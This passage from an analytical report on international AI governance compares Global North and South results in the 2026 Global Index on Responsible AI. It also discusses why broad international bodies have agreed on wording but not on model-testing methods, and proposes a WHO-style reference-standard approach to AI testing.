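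The count also measures participation in declarations and principles, none of which specifies a test. A country could have joined all seven without influencing how anyone measures a model's capabilities. A similar count for joint testing would show much lower participation, since the Network's members and the EU's member states together make up about a sixth of the UN's members.

In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) measured what governments do at home. Researchers in 135 countries answered up to 382 survey questions about laws, policies, government projects and the work of civil society between November 2023 and September 2025. They assessed 376 government frameworks. The team turned the evidence into a score out of 100 and penalised governments that use AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights.

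| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 27 |
| Average number of topics that national frameworks cover | 11.1, up from 8.2 in the first edition | 4.7, up from 2.5 |
| Share of framework cases that are not binding | 42% | 78% |

Countries in the Global South account for 203 of the 306 new cases in which a national framework covers one of the Index's topics. But most of these frameworks are voluntary, and the researchers found evidence that governments had put frameworks into practice in only 45% of cases in the Global South, compared with 55% worldwide.

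The Index is a limited measure of exclusion. It scores national governance, not a country's part in international drafting, so it cannot update the UN's figure of 118. It also takes a human rights approach, informed by the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, so a government with other priorities might reject the scoring. Adams and colleagues admit that a country responsible for serious abuses could still do fairly well on other parts of the Index. The data end before Vietnam passed its law and before the autumn 2026 declarations.

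The two forewords to the Index explain the gap differently. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme lists several causes, including weak bargaining power and a lack of infrastructure, money and technical staff. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, rejects the idea that poorer countries simply need to catch up. He points out that Peru has written a comprehensive binding law and argues that what such countries lack is bargaining power, because they depend on technology that others build.

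The disagreement affects what wider participation should look like. If Opp's practical obstacles matter most, training and shared laboratories would help Sierra Leone more than joining another committee. If Dhar is right, trained testers in Sierra Leone would still have to use whatever method Britain and the United States chose, and African governments would gain more by negotiating as a group. Both arguments probably apply to testing, since a country needs a laboratory to tell whether a foreign test suits it and allies to get the test changed.

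Including a government in a global drafting process also does not guarantee that its people are represented. Only 36 of the 135 countries have a working mechanism for civil society to take part in AI governance, so many governments would join without having consulted the unions, patients or consumers whom the standard affects.

### Why broad bodies have agreed on words and not tests

Six organisations with memberships from seven to 193 have produced a definition, a questionnaire, a treaty, guides, a strategy and several resolutions, but no method for testing a model. This record fits the conclusion of many observers that broad bodies can agree on wording more readily than on tests. Part of the reason is that testing requires computing power, staff and access to models, while a country can adopt a definition quickly without them.

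The organisations in the table lack people who run tests, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the breadth of their membership. The United States and China have not agreed on what counts as an incident, even though they are only two countries. ISO and IEC's AI committee has dozens of members and has published methods for testing how robust neural networks are. The government institutes got matching scores in their joint tests only after engineers had compared their software. Diplomats would struggle to write a cyber test even in a bilateral negotiation.

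The World Health Organization, a UN agency with 194 member states, shows how a few specialists can do the technical work of measurement while a broad membership gives it authority. One of its committees adopts reference materials, such as samples of known strength, for vaccines and other biological medicines, and laboratories everywhere calibrate their tests against them. One British laboratory prepares most of these materials, and laboratories in several countries try them out before the committee adopts them.

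AI testing could follow some of the same steps as vaccine standards. The Network's institutes could prepare a reference test, laboratories in non-member countries could try it, and a UN body could endorse it. But a vaccine sample can serve for years, while a hacking test may become too easy within months. The wider membership would therefore have to approve a procedure for replacing tasks and leave the choice of tasks to the laboratories.

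### Whether broad texts prepare outsiders to accept a test

Defenders of the broad bodies see these bodies' vague texts as preparation for more specific standards. A government that has endorsed independent testing in principle has a reason to accept a test that a smaller group later designs. Its ministers can tell parliament that they are carrying out their own commitment rather than copying a foreign rule. The OECD definition partly supports this argument, because the G20 endorsed principles from the same text years before legislators outside the OECD began to borrow its wording.

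No government outside the Network is yet known to have adopted one of its testing methods because of a UN resolution or the Paris Declaration. Bank capital rules spread widely without any earlier text of this kind, so standards can spread without broad endorsement. Such endorsement may matter more for AI standards, because outsiders have less to lose by refusing to adopt them.

A state can also endorse common standards and still reject a particular one. Sierra Leone could sign the Paris Declaration and later reject, or demand changes to, a test of harmful answers that covers English but not Krio, the language most of its people speak. Because the declaration's text is broad, Sierra Leone could reasonably say that it had agreed to "common" standards and that this one was not common. China could likewise cite the UN's role to reject any method from a group it had not joined.

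Support for a general text can also disappear when a government changes. The United States proposed the General Assembly's resolution in March 2024. It also helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty and signed it. In February 2026, it voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel.
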